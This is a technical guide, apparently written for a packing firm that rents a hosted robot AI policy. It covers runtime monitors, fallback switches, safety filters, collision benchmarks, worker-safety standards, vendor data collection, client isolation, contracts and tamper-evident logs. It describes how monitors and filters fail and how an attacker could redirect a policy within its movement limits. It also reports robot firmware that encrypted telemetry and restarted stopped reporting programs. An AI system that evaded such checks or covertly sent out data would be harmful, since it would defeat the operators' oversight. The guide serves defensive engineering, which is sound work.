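| Monitor | Decides whether the arm could still recover after the proposed action | It rejects the action before recovery becomes impossible, even with delays and sensor errors |
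| Switch | Connects the policy or the fallback to the motors | The policy cannot bypass it, and it still works if the vendor's software crashes |
| Fallback controller | Brings the arm to a safe state | It keeps the arm within its limits from every state the monitor accepts |

The proof depends on the set of recoverable states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as those from which the fallback can keep the machine safe forever, given its inertia. The monitor shrinks this set by the greatest distance the machine could move before the next check. For an arm travelling at 1 m/s with a check every 20 milliseconds, that distance is two centimetres.

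*Certified Control* (2021) calls a simple fallback a small trusted base, as long as nothing else can interfere with it. The packing firm should therefore run the monitor, switch and fallback on a controller that the vendor's client library cannot alter.

Sometimes the best fallback controller is too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks while the machine runs. Before accepting a command, a monitor checks that a safe sequence of fallback commands would still be available after it. In the paper's simulations, this prevented collisions between F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

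The firm also has to decide when the policy gets control back. If the switch returns control as soon as the arm is safe, the policy may immediately repeat the same command, making the arm jerk as control switches back and forth. A latched switch keeps the fallback controller active until a separate condition is met, such as a worker pressing a reset button.

### From braking distance to a safe set

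A car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour hasn't crashed yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states that break no rule now from states that are actually safe. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state x so that the state is safe when h(x) ≥ 0.

For an arm moving straight towards a boundary, let d be the distance left, v the speed, a the braking deceleration and τ the delay before braking starts. The arm covers vτ during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking, so it can stop in time if

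vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d

and the safe set is h(x) = d − vτ − v²/(2a) ≥ 0. With 0.2 m to the boundary, braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.05 s, the highest safe speed is

v = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2ad) = −0.25 + √2.0625 ≈ 1.19 m/s

The calculation assumes that the arm doesn't speed up during the delay. The check must run beside the robot because, if the station had to wait half a second for a stop command from a distant server, the same arm could travel at only 0.37 m/s.

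### The smallest safe correction

A safety filter changes an unsafe command instead of handing control to a different controller. Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a safe-set function h with a limit on how fast it may fall:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here u is the command, ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is a positive number the engineer chooses. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary but not at all at the boundary, where h is zero. If the machine starts in the safe set and every command meets the condition, it stays there.

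The filter then finds the permitted command closest to the one from the policy:

u_safe = the u that minimises ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

Suppose the command is a speed v towards the boundary, and h is the remaining distance d. Moving at speed v reduces d at the same rate, so ḣ = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ αd. With α set to 5 per second and 0.2 m left, the limit is 1 m/s. If the policy commands 0.6 m/s, the filter passes the command unchanged, but it reduces a command of 1.5 m/s to 1 m/s. At 0.1 m, the limit falls to 0.5 m/s.

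This rule can require faster deceleration than the motors can deliver. An arm that follows the limit exactly must decelerate at α²d, which is 5 m/s² at 0.2 m but 10 m/s² at 0.4 m. The firm would have to cap the speed at 1 m/s everywhere or choose a smaller α. It should also allow for delay in the distance readings. If each reading is 0.05 s old, subtracting the distance the arm has covered since then lowers the limit at 0.2 m to 0.8 m/s.

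A real arm has many points to protect, and each adds a condition to the same calculation, called a quadratic program. The program is small enough to solve within milliseconds, but a solution may not exist. For example, two obstacles approaching from opposite sides can leave no permitted command, so the design needs a fallback.

Engineers disagree about whether switching or filtering is more prone to chattering, meaning rapid changes in the command. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering with switching and say that filters avoid it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists it as a drawback of filters and a reason to prefer Simplex. The packing firm should look for chattering in trials of either method.

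### Filters around vision-language-action models

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter called AEGIS and a simulated benchmark called SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to LIBERO tasks. Before the arm moves, a vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to cause a collision. AEGIS fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around that obstacle and another around the robot's hand, then corrects any movement that would make the two ellipsoids touch. Several teams have since built on this method. All the results below use π0.5 as the policy.

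*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) protects the wrist and forearm as well as the hand, and tracks the obstacle as it moves. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) maps all the occupied space around the arm instead of picking out one obstacle, and also protects whatever the gripper is holding. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's internal attention values to find the object the robot is reaching for, then treats everything else as an obstacle.

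| Filter | Simulated test | Collisions, without and with filter | Tasks completed, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | Six conditions, five with moving hazards | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still obstacles | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| AEGIS, retested by Wilkinson and colleagues | Still obstacles | 76.9% → 27.0% | 49.1% → 68.1% |
| Park and colleagues | Moving obstacles | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |

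The teams define a collision differently, so only the two tests with stationary obstacles are directly comparable. Agarwal counts any disturbance that moves the hazard more than a millimetre. If we count only runs in which the robot touched the hazard, his filter reduced collisions from 53.9 to 13.2 per cent.

On average, the filters reduced the number of completed tasks only slightly, and some increased it, because a collision can ruin a task. But some losses were larger. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter cut success from 49.5 to 39.0 per cent on the tasks that vary the object to pick up. The arm sometimes kept trying to grasp an object that the filter prevented it from touching. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, protecting the whole forearm raised the share of runs that ended safely but unfinished from 1.5 to 21.9 per cent. In the packing hall, a person would have to finish the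 order after each such run.

Agarwal also tried the filter on a small physical arm. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without. By the acceptance test's formula, the true contact rate with the filter could still be 41 per cent.

The protection weakened only slightly when the policy used less computation. Agarwal ran π0.5 with half as many refinement passes and a shorter input, as a vendor might do to cut costs. In one test with a moving hazard, collisions stayed at about 23 per cent, while task success fell by 4.2 percentage points. With stationary hazards, collisions rose by 1.75 points.

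### Why filtered arms still collide

Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS prevents the arm's hand from hitting the chosen obstacle, but the proof assumes that the system has picked the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose both it and the hand. In practice, each assumption can fail:

- **Wrong object.** In 6 of 624 runs, the model that names the hazard in Agarwal's system gave a plausible but incorrect name, and the filter protected something else.
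- **Old position.** Park and colleagues tested a filter that located the obstacle only once, at the start. When obstacles moved, the arm collided in 71 per cent of runs, almost as often as with no filter.
- **Missing parts.** When Wilkinson and colleagues stopped protecting the held object, the share of runs without a collision fell from 91.2 to 76.7 per cent.
- **No permitted command.** If Agarwal's program finds no solution, it executes the policy's original action. Park and colleagues specify an emergency stop, which the packing firm should also require.

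The firm could put the filters of Agarwal or Wilkinson and colleagues around a hosted policy, because these filters need only the policy's actions and the renter's own sensors. Park and colleagues' filter needs access to the model's internals.

The same is true of a method that builds the limits into the way the policy generates actions. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports results for eight scenes with different target objects. On average, the arm avoided collisions in 84 per cent of runs, compared with 75 per cent for AEGIS, but took about 50 per cent more steps. A vendor would have to install this method, and a renter would have to trust the vendor to keep it switched on.

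### Force and speed limits near people

These experiments mostly tested ways to protect bottles and boxes. To protect people, the packing firm should start with ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including its safeguards. According to ANSI, the US standards body, the revision also added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety.

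Part 2 now contains the rules for robots that share space with people, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists three forms of collaboration: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting.

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before a person can reach it. Suppose the arm is moving at 1.19 m/s and a worker approaches at 1.6 m/s, a walking speed commonly used in planning. The arm needs 0.29 s to react and stop, during which it travels 0.2 m and the worker travels 0.46 m. The firm would have to trigger the stop while the worker is still at least 0.66 m from the arm, plus allowances for sensor error and an outstretched hand.

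Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch a person but limits how hard. The 2016 version of ISO/TS 15066 set a limit of 140 newtons for clamping a hand, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and twice that for a brief impact. The limits vary by body part, and pressure has separate limits, so an installer should take the figures from the current standard. The force limits are for blunt contact, so they don't protect a person from a knife in the gripper.

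The standard also specifies how reliable safety functions must be. According to IDEC, a maker of safety switches, the 2025 edition divides robots into two classes by mass, force and speed. Very weak robots usually need only performance level b, but IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of robots to be in the stricter Class II.

The older edition of ISO 10218 required performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. It also required two-channel hardware, so that one fault could not disable the protection. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the revision drops the two-channel requirement if the probability of a dangerous failure is low enough.

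None of the VLA experiments comes close to demonstrating that reliability. The packing firm should rely on certified speed, force and stopping functions to protect workers, and add a camera-based filter to protect goods and equipment.

### Separate sensors and stop buttons

A safety system that uses the policy's camera can fail along with the policy. In Agarwal's physical tests, one external camera supplied images to both the policy and the safety filter, so a smudged lens could have corrupted the input to both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor to reduce shared failures. The packing firm could use a laser scanner wired directly to the safety controller, so that false data on the robot's computer cannot affect the detection of people.

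Sensors can also fail without warning. The safety controller should check for a regular signal, or heartbeat, from each one and stop the arm if the signal is missing or the sensor gives an impossible reading.

An emergency stop button must work without the policy, the planner or the network. If a worker takes one second to notice danger and press the button, an arm at 1.19 m/s will have moved more than a metre. The button is therefore too slow to prevent most collisions, but it is useful for ending a jam or a repeated fault.

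### Late, lost and outdated replies

A full chunk lasts one second. If a worker reaches across the table after the camera takes the picture, the remaining actions in the chunk are still based on that picture.

In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando (2026) argues that a robot should treat a model's output as a proposal rather than a command. Each proposal would include an expiry time, such as 500 milliseconds, and a fallback in case a check fails. The paper reports no experiments, but the packing firm could attach an expiry time and a fallback to each chunk.

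The time limit should run from the moment the camera takes the picture, because a reply can already be old when it arrives. With a delay of 240 milliseconds and a limit of 500, the arm could use only 13 actions from each chunk. Each station would then need almost four new chunks a second, and the hall would send about 77 requests a second instead of 40. The firm might set a longer limit inside a locked cage and a shorter one beside people.

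The station should also discard the rest of a chunk when:

- a person or object enters the area that the arm is about to cross;
- the arm is no longer where the chunk assumed it would be, for example because the filter has corrected several actions;
- the planner changes the instruction;
- the arm has stopped for any reason.

The second case matters because the policy plans a chunk of actions in advance and can't adjust to the filter's corrections until its next observation. Continuing with the old actions could push the arm into the same obstacle again. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore treat the chunk as a path to follow. Their filter recalculates the movement 150 times a second, while the policy sends a new chunk only ten times a second.

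Replies can also arrive in the wrong order. The client should number its requests and ignore any reply older than the one in use. If no valid reply arrives, the station must start braking before the current actions expire. An arm at 1.19 m/s needs about a quarter of a second to stop. Once the arm has stopped, it should wait for actions based on a new picture.

### What counts as a safe stop

The engineers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" above preventing collisions in their requirements, because an automatic recovery can itself cause an accident. Stopping a robot can also cause an accident.

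Cutting power to an arm that is holding a mug may open the gripper or let the arm sag before its brakes engage. A better stop slows the arm under power, keeps the gripper closed, applies the brakes and only then cuts power to the joints. The firm should choose a gripper that stays closed without power and test the stop with the heaviest item in the catalogue.

Holding the arm still can also be dangerous. If it has trapped someone's hand, the hand stays trapped. The worker needs a way to push the arm back or release its brakes, and the firm has to check that doing so won't drop the load.

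A humanoid that loses power while standing will probably fall. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar problem with aeroplanes, which can't stop in mid-air and may need to circle as a fallback. A balancing robot might lower itself into a stable crouch before switching off, if its motors still work and it has enough room. People should stay far enough away that the robot can't fall on them if the crouch fails.

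ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, according to a proposal published by MTA, a British manufacturing trade body. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill this gap, but it was still a committee draft in June 2026. A renter who runs a policy on a humanoid therefore has less established guidance than one who runs it on a fixed arm.

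### What a movement limit cannot catch

Suppose an order calls for a mug and the arm packs a kitchen knife. The arm stays over the table, moves at a permitted speed and places the knife gently in the box. The value of h(x) stays positive throughout because it depends only on positions and speeds. An attacker who redirects the policy's goal can also stay within every limit.

The firm can prevent some task mistakes with movement rules. For example, the safety controller could enforce the acceptance-test rule that keeps the gripper closed until the item is near the bottom of the box. This would prevent the early release caused by the yellow sticker, as long as the controller has the right position for the box. But it would not detect that the gripper is holding the wrong item.

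Ando separates these problems into layers. Physical limits and runtime checks restrict how the robot moves. An operational check tests whether the action is allowed at this site and time, and a semantic check tests whether the intended result is dangerous.

### Task-level monitors

A task-level monitor checks what the robot is accomplishing. The packing firm can build several from ordinary equipment:

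| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode scan of each item | The wrong product | An extra item that the arm never scans |
| Scale under the box | A missing or extra item | A light blade, or a wrong item of similar weight |
| Metal detector | A blade among textiles | A blade among metal goods |
| Separate camera and image model | Visible mistakes | Anything hidden under another item |

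The barcode scanner, scale and metal detector don't depend on the policy or on another neural network. They are also fairly easy to test. The firm can place a blade in each of 59 sample parcels and see whether the metal detector finds every one.

Some newer monitors accept rules in ordinary language. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains one filter to enforce several such rules, including rules about the order of steps. The version that used camera images reduced collisions, but they remained frequent in grabbing and wiping tasks. A language model can also write the program that checks a task. Wan and colleagues note that developers sometimes test only whether such a program runs, though a program that runs can still check the wrong thing.

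False alarms are a serious problem when mistakes are rare. Suppose one parcel in 100,000 contains a dangerous wrong item, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of good parcels. At 12,000 orders a day, it would raise about 120 false alarms daily and catch a dangerous parcel about once every nine days, which is more than 1,000 false alarms for each real one. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch it off.

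The firm can reduce this burden with a second check on flagged parcels. If a worker can reweigh or scan a parcel in ten seconds, 120 alarms a day take 20 minutes.

### Human confirmation

Ando's proposals also specify whether the robot may act once its checks pass or must wait for a person's approval. Nobody could approve every chunk at 40 requests a second. Approving every finished order is possible but expensive, since 12,000 orders a day at five seconds each would take almost 17 hours of work.

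Human checks are more useful for orders where a mistake would be serious. If 1 per cent of orders contain something sharp, confirming those 120 parcels would take ten minutes. But this check would miss a blade that the arm put in an ordinary parcel, so the firm still needs the metal detector or scale for the other orders.

The robot can also ask for help. Wan and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which asks a person for help when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a limit on how often it may ask. The request has to come early enough for the person to act, which is easier when there is an unfamiliar product on the table than when the arm is already swinging towards someone.

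The confirmation should come just before a step that is hard to undo. For a parcel, that step is leaving the hall, because a worker can still open the box before then. The worker should look at the contents or an image from a separate camera, rather than rely on the planner's report that the order is complete. The firm could also keep knives on shelves that the arms cannot reach and have people pack orders that include them by hand.

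## Isolating the vendor's software and limiting what it learns

A safety filter that limits the rented policy's actions doesn't stop the vendor from learning about the packing hall. A hosted policy needs pictures of the table to choose a movement, so every station sends them to the vendor all day, along with joint readings and the planner's instructions. The firm has also uploaded recordings of its own packing for fine-tuning. Real vendors probably handle similar footage already, since Physical Intelligence's partners include Ultra, whose robots pack warehouse orders (中村, 2026, *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*).

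### What leaves the packing hall

Suppose each station has three cameras and each compressed picture is 50 kilobytes. The hall sends 1.44 million requests in a ten-hour day.

| Data | Further assumption | Volume per day |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Three with every request | 216 GB |
| Joint readings | 14 numbers of four bytes | 81 MB |
| Instructions | 100 bytes each | 144 MB |

The total would be higher if the cameras streamed continuously to the cloud, as in the arrangement LiveKit describes. At two megabits per second for each of the 60 cameras, the hall would send 540 GB of video a day. Fifty hours of training recordings at the same quality would add a one-time 135 GB.

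The joint readings are tiny by comparison, but they show when each gripper closes, and therefore roughly how many items the firm packs and when its shifts start. The instructions name the products, so the vendor could count the mugs the firm sold. The pictures can show unreleased goods, the layout of the hall, customers' addresses on labels, and the faces of workers who clear jams. The training recordings show how skilled packers do the job, which could be valuable to a vendor that also serves the firm's competitors.

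### Measurements of Unitree's robots

The robot's own firmware may send data too. In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, recorded messages inside Unitree's G1 humanoid just before the robot encrypted them. Over ten minutes, it sent reports of about 4.5 kilobytes on its battery, orientation, joints, running programs and computer load. It was set to send one every 300 seconds.

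Unitree replied on 29 September, in a statement covered by Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). The two accounts differ on several points:

| | Mayoral-Vilches | Unitree |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent | Detailed readings from the body and computer | Basic data such as serial number and health status |
| Destination | Servers in China | Servers in Singapore or the customer's region |
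| Start of connection | Within five seconds of start-up | Only after the owner connects the robot to the internet |
| Consent | No request, privacy policy or opt-out found | No private or sensitive data without authorisation |

Some of these differences may be due to wording, since Unitree could count joint temperatures as health status. According to iTiger's *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities*, the company also says that owners authorise the internet connection themselves when they want online functions. But an owner who connects a robot to Wi-Fi to use one function hasn't necessarily agreed to regular reports on its movements.

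The evidence that the robot sends audio and video to outside servers is much weaker. The abstract of Mayoral-Vilches's study says that it sends both. But in *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter paper on the same tests, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) concede that their limited inspection could not confirm this. They did find microphone and camera streams passing between programs inside the robot, along with software that could send video to the cloud.

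The study's figures also conflict. It reports that the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server in ten minutes, an average of about 2.5 kilobits per second, but it also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second, about 400 times higher. The higher rate would be enough for video, while 187,378 bytes would hold fewer than four of the packing hall's pictures. The robot also kept a separate connection open for its chat program, so the byte count doesn't cover everything it could have sent.

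Benn Jordan, a YouTuber and amateur security researcher, tested a Unitree robot dog in 2026. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reports that Jordan found highly suspicious traffic to Chinese servers when the robot seemed to be unobserved. HotNews.ro's *Un bărbat care a cumpărat un robocâine de pază* quotes his claim that some or all Unitree robots secretly send heavily encrypted information to China. Encrypted traffic shows that the robot made a connection, but not what it sent. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* describes the dispute over the G1 as unresolved.

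A buyer can reasonably conclude that a connected G1 sent out data about its own condition, but not that it streamed video to China. A renter using a hosted policy already knows that pictures leave the building, so the main uncertainty is what the vendor does with them.

### What the API terms leave open

Neither Physical Intelligence nor Generalist appears to have published data terms for its robot API, though customers admitted from the waitlists may have private agreements. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* predicts that customers' experience will reach the model makers, and Physical Intelligence says it learns from customers' use of its models.

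A vendor can train its base model on a customer's recordings. Physical Intelligence compared versions of its π0.6 model that were trained, before the final fine-tuning, with and without data from Weave, a laundry-folding company. Weave was a close partner, so the comparison doesn't show how Physical Intelligence treats recordings that ordinary API customers upload.

Some services for other kinds of models have clearer terms. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use*, for a service that fine-tunes models customers can download, let the company use customers' datasets as needed to provide the service and comply with the law. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes a term that forbids Anthropic from training models on customers' requests and replies. This term is easier to apply than Thinking Machines' wording, under which a vendor could argue that improving its models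 is part of providing the service.

Before uploading anything, the packing firm should get written answers to these questions:

- How long does the vendor keep pictures from ordinary requests, including copies in logs and backups?
- May it train on those pictures or on uploaded recordings, and may other customers use the resulting models?
- Which employees and subcontractors can view them?
- If the firm asks for deletion, does the vendor also delete the models it trained on the data?

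If the vendor kept every request for 30 days, it would hold about 130 million pictures of the hall. Deleting them later wouldn't remove their influence from any model already trained on them. To remove it, the vendor would usually have to retrain from an earlier version of the model.

### Isolating the client library

The firm can also limit what the vendor receives. *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), recommends controls wherever two parts of a robot exchange data. Each control should restrict who may communicate and what they may send, enforce safe bounds on what is sent, and keep a record.

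The vendor's client library normally has the same permissions as the program that loads it, so if that program can control the cameras and arms, the library can too. The firm should therefore run the library in a separate process, under an account that can't open the cameras, the arm controllers or the firm's files. A small program written by the firm takes the pictures, passes them to the library and receives the actions.

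Running the library in a separate process under its own account adds little delay. Three uncompressed pictures of 640 by 480 pixels take up about 2.8 megabytes, and a computer that copies three gigabytes per second can pass them to another process in about a millisecond. The larger drawback is the engineers' time. A flaw in the operating system could also let the library escape from its account. A separate small computer gives better protection, but the firm would have to buy and maintain 20 of them.

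If the vendor documents its message format, the firm could write its own client and run none of the vendor's code. *XPolicyLab* reports a controlled study in which a common standard cut the time to integrate one policy from more than five hours to two. That work was on the policy's side of the connection, so it gives only a rough idea of the effort of writing a client.

### Checking every reply

A reply with the fixed layout of 50 rows of 14 numbers is 2,800 bytes long, at four bytes per number. The firm's program should reject replies of any other length, and also special values such as infinity that could disrupt a motor controller. *XPolicyLab* sends its messages in MessagePack, a data format, so the receiver can read the numbers without running code from the sender.

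Each number also needs limits. If a joint may turn no faster than two radians per second, two targets 20 milliseconds apart can differ by at most 0.04 radians. The program can check all 700 numbers in far less than a millisecond.

Limits that are too tight will reject good replies. If the program wrongly rejected one chunk in 10,000, it would do so 144 times a day across the whole hall. The firm can find such mistakes beforehand by running the checks on every chunk it saved during the acceptance test.

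### Blocking other connections

A firewall outside the robot should block every outgoing connection except those the firm has approved. The client library needs to connect to the vendor's gateway, but the arms' firmware usually needs no internet access. Mayoral-Vilches recommends blocking the address range that the G1 contacted and putting robots on a separate network. A list of approved destinations is safer than a list of blocked ones, because a manufacturer can move its servers to a new address.

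The firewall adds almost no delay, but if the vendor moves its gateway without warning, the firewall cuts all 20 stations off from their policy and work stops. Blocking the arms' connections also prevents automatic firmware updates, so someone has to download, check and install each one. For sensitive sites, Mayoral-Vilches recommends complete disconnection, which would also rule out a hosted policy.

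The firewall can't limit what the vendor learns through its own gateway. Unusually heavy traffic might reveal a leak, but only a large one. A packing station that sends 300 kilobytes per second sends 180 megabytes in ten minutes, so the G1's 187 kilobytes would add about 0.1 per cent, far too little to stand out.

### Sending smaller or masked pictures

Before passing a picture to the client library, the firm's program can crop it to the packing table or mask part of it. A fixed mask works for a camera above the table. The wrist cameras move with the arms, so the program would have to recalculate their masks from the joint positions or use another model to find people and labels.

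That model would have to be very reliable. Suppose every address label appears in 20 pictures and the model has a 1 per cent chance of missing it in each one. If the misses are independent, at least one readable picture of the label gets through for 18 per cent of orders, or about 2,200 a day. The firm could avoid the problem by sticking on the labels after the boxes leave the stations.

A policy tuned on full pictures may work badly when parts of them are masked with black rectangles, so the firm should mask the training recordings in the same way and run the acceptance test on masked pictures. The basic test of 299 trials takes 15 hours on one station. If the masks hide workers, the policy can't respond to an approaching hand, which is another reason to have separate sensors stop the arms.

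### Running the policy on the premises

If the policy runs on a computer in the packing hall, the pictures don't have to leave the building, and there is no delay from the internet connection. LiveKit gives three reasons for using the cloud instead: it can run models too large for a robot's own computer, operators can update policies without reinstalling software on the robots, and several robots can share the hardware. But a server in the hall can do all of this for the 20 stations.

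The firm has to buy that hardware. Suppose one graphics processor takes 100 milliseconds to produce a chunk and handles one request at a time. The hall's 40 requests a second would keep four processors fully busy, and the firm would want at least one more in case one failed.

The choice of models may be worse, because vendors often keep their newest ones for the API. Adapting an older one also takes work. When Physical Intelligence released versions of π0 tuned for the two-armed ALOHA robot, it warned that they might be quite sensitive to the overall setup, although it had run them on a new ALOHA station. The packing firm would need to tune such a policy to its own arms and repeat the full acceptance test.

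The firm has to run the sealed program on its own server and block the program's internet access, because the program could otherwise send pictures out.

### Using a TEE on the vendor's server

If the firm must use a hosted policy, a trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep the pictures from the vendor's staff. The encrypted connection must end inside the TEE, and the software there must delete the pictures after each reply. The firm or its auditor has to read that software, since a program inside a TEE could still save every picture to a disk outside it. The training recordings need the same protection, so fine-tuning must also run in a TEE.

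The TEE would probably slow replies slightly, as TEEs did in the language-model tests by Cai and colleagues. The vendor would also be unable to learn from the firm's pictures and might charge more as a result. The protection can still fail if someone with physical access steals the processor's keys.

### When security hides the traffic

The protections that keep a vendor's model secret can also prevent the renter from checking what data the robot sends out. The G1 encrypted its reports and the settings that specified where to send them, and it restarted any reporting program that someone stopped. Mayoral-Vilches could read the messages only because he had gained deep access to the robot's operating system. Stronger protections against theft might also have blocked that access.

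The same conflict arises when a vendor supplies a policy that runs in a TEE on the renter's robot. The TEE prevents the renter from copying the weights, but it also hides whatever the program sends the vendor over an encrypted connection. The renter's firewall can record only the destination, time and size of each message.

The vendor doesn't need that connection to protect its weights. They can stay encrypted even if the sealed program can communicate only with the firm's own client, receiving pictures and returning actions. If the vendor charges by operating time, the program can write a daily usage report that the firm can read, with a signature to prevent the firm from changing the total. The firm then sends the report to the vendor.

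Even a readable report could contain hidden data, for example in the last digits of a number. A limit of one kilobyte a day would be too small for a 50-kilobyte picture but enough for a sales total. If the vendor insists on an unlimited encrypted connection, the firm should assume the vendor can receive everything the sealed program sees.

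## Contracts, records and legal liability

The packing firm can install a firewall and a safety filter on its own, but it needs the vendor to agree to keep an old version in service, admit an auditor or pay for an injury. The firm should get these promises in writing and keep records good enough to prove who broke them.

### Six terms to ask for

Intrinsic, Google's robotics group, supplies a control system, IntrinsicOS, and tools for building the robot applications that run on it. Its platform terms and *Robot Operating Terms of Service* show what a customer gets without negotiating.

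| Term | What the packing firm could ask for | What Intrinsic's published terms provide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The accepted version, named by its hash, until the firm approves another | Intrinsic may change or end services at any time, unless an order states otherwise |
| Notice | 30 days in writing, with both versions running | Advance notice of IntrinsicOS updates; for other harmful changes, Intrinsic "may" notify the customer |
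| Outside auditor | A yearly visit, and another after any injury | No such right in either document |
| Incident reports | A warning within 24 hours if the same version hurts someone at any customer's site | The customer must detect and respond to incidents; neither document gives Intrinsic a matching duty |
| Continued service | A copy of the policy that the firm can use if the vendor fails | Robots may stop working when an account ends |
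| Liability | The vendor pays for harm caused by its own faults | The customer covers injury claims by third parties |

An order takes precedence over Intrinsic's platform terms, so a customer with enough bargaining power can write its own conditions into the order. An individual with a robot arm probably lacks that power, and may do better with a policy whose weights can be downloaded and kept.

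Even advance notice may not leave enough time for testing. Intrinsic's customers must install critical updates within 15 days, or Intrinsic may suspend their access or install the update itself. The packing firm could repeat its 299 trials in that time, but it would have no right to stay on the old version if the new one failed. Each robot must also contact Intrinsic at least once a month, so the firm could not keep its robots permanently disconnected.

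Incident reports are valuable because a vendor receives them from many customers. A fault that spoils one order in a million would appear about every 83 days in the packing hall. A vendor serving 100 similar halls could see it more than once a day.

The firm can ask for escrow so that it can keep using the policy if the vendor goes bankrupt or ends the service. The vendor deposits the weights, serving code and instructions with a neutral company, which releases them to the firm in either case. The deposit must include each version the firm accepts, any decryption keys and a licence to use the deposited material. The firm should run the policy from the deposit once and repeat some trials, because otherwise it may not notice a missing file until the vendor has gone.

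The liability terms matter most after an injury. Suppose the firm pays Intrinsic 10,000 dollars a month and an injured worker claims 500,000 dollars. Intrinsic caps its liability for direct damages at the last 12 months' fees, here 120,000 dollars, except in cases such as gross negligence or fraud. The firm also agrees to cover injury claims arising from its use of the service. The promise to cover claims has no exception for faults in Intrinsic's software and no cap on what the firm pays.

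Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) give no warranty for robotics models. Customers operate their hardware entirely at their own risk and may not use the models where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Under a strict reading, this could rule out using the models to control a packing arm beside a worker. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* normally limit previews to testing but exempt the planner Gemini Robotics ER 2.0 from that limit. A customer could therefore be allowed to use the planner commercially but still bear all the risk of the robot's movements.

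Google also forbids attempts to reverse engineer its models. A firm renting a policy should have any such clause explicitly allow acceptance tests and replay tests. Physical Intelligence plans to keep giving customers its latest models, so a customer who wants an older one should get a separate promise that it will be provided.

### Records for finding the cause

After an accident, investigators have to follow each movement from the camera to the motor. They need records from several points along the way.

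| Record | Who creates it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures, joint readings and instruction, with the time of capture | The station | What the policy received |
| Returned actions and a hash of the request, both signed | The vendor's server | What the policy returned |
| Actions before and after each correction | The safety filter | Whether the filter changed anything |
| Measured joint positions and scanner signals | The arm and its sensors | What moved and whether a person was near |
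| Version identifiers, settings and attestation evidence | The server and the station | Which software was running |

The computers' clocks must also match. If the scanner's clock is 200 milliseconds behind the arm's, the log may show a worker entering the area before the arm started moving, when it was already moving. In 200 milliseconds, an arm travelling at 1 m/s covers 20 centimetres.

The returned actions take up about four gigabytes a day, so the firm can keep them for years. Thirty days of pictures would need about 6.5 terabytes, which is also manageable. The firm could delete older pictures but keep their hashes, and preserve everything recorded around the time of an incident. Since the pictures may show workers' faces, the firm should limit who can open them.

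### Making changes visible

The firm could edit its own log after an accident, and the vendor could edit the server's. A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each entry includes a fingerprint of everything before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

In a hash-chained log, changing record 500 changes its hash and every later hash. But whoever owns the log can recalculate the whole chain, so each side must give its latest hash to someone else. The firm and the vendor could exchange signed hashes every minute and send copies to an independent timestamping service. Neither could then rewrite the earlier records without creating a mismatch with the shared hashes.

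This leaves up to a minute of recent records, about 2,400 requests across the hall, that the firm could still alter. The firm cannot invent a reply because the vendor signs each one, and requests are numbered consecutively, so a missing entry leaves a gap.

The firm may want to show investigators one request without revealing the rest of that day's requests. It can arrange the day's hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs until only one remains. The firm can then prove that a record is one of 1.44 million by supplying at most 21 other hashes, or 672 bytes.

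These methods detect changes made after recording. A faulty camera or compromised computer can still put false data into the log, so investigators should compare the log with footage from the separate camera above the table.

### An injury at station 7

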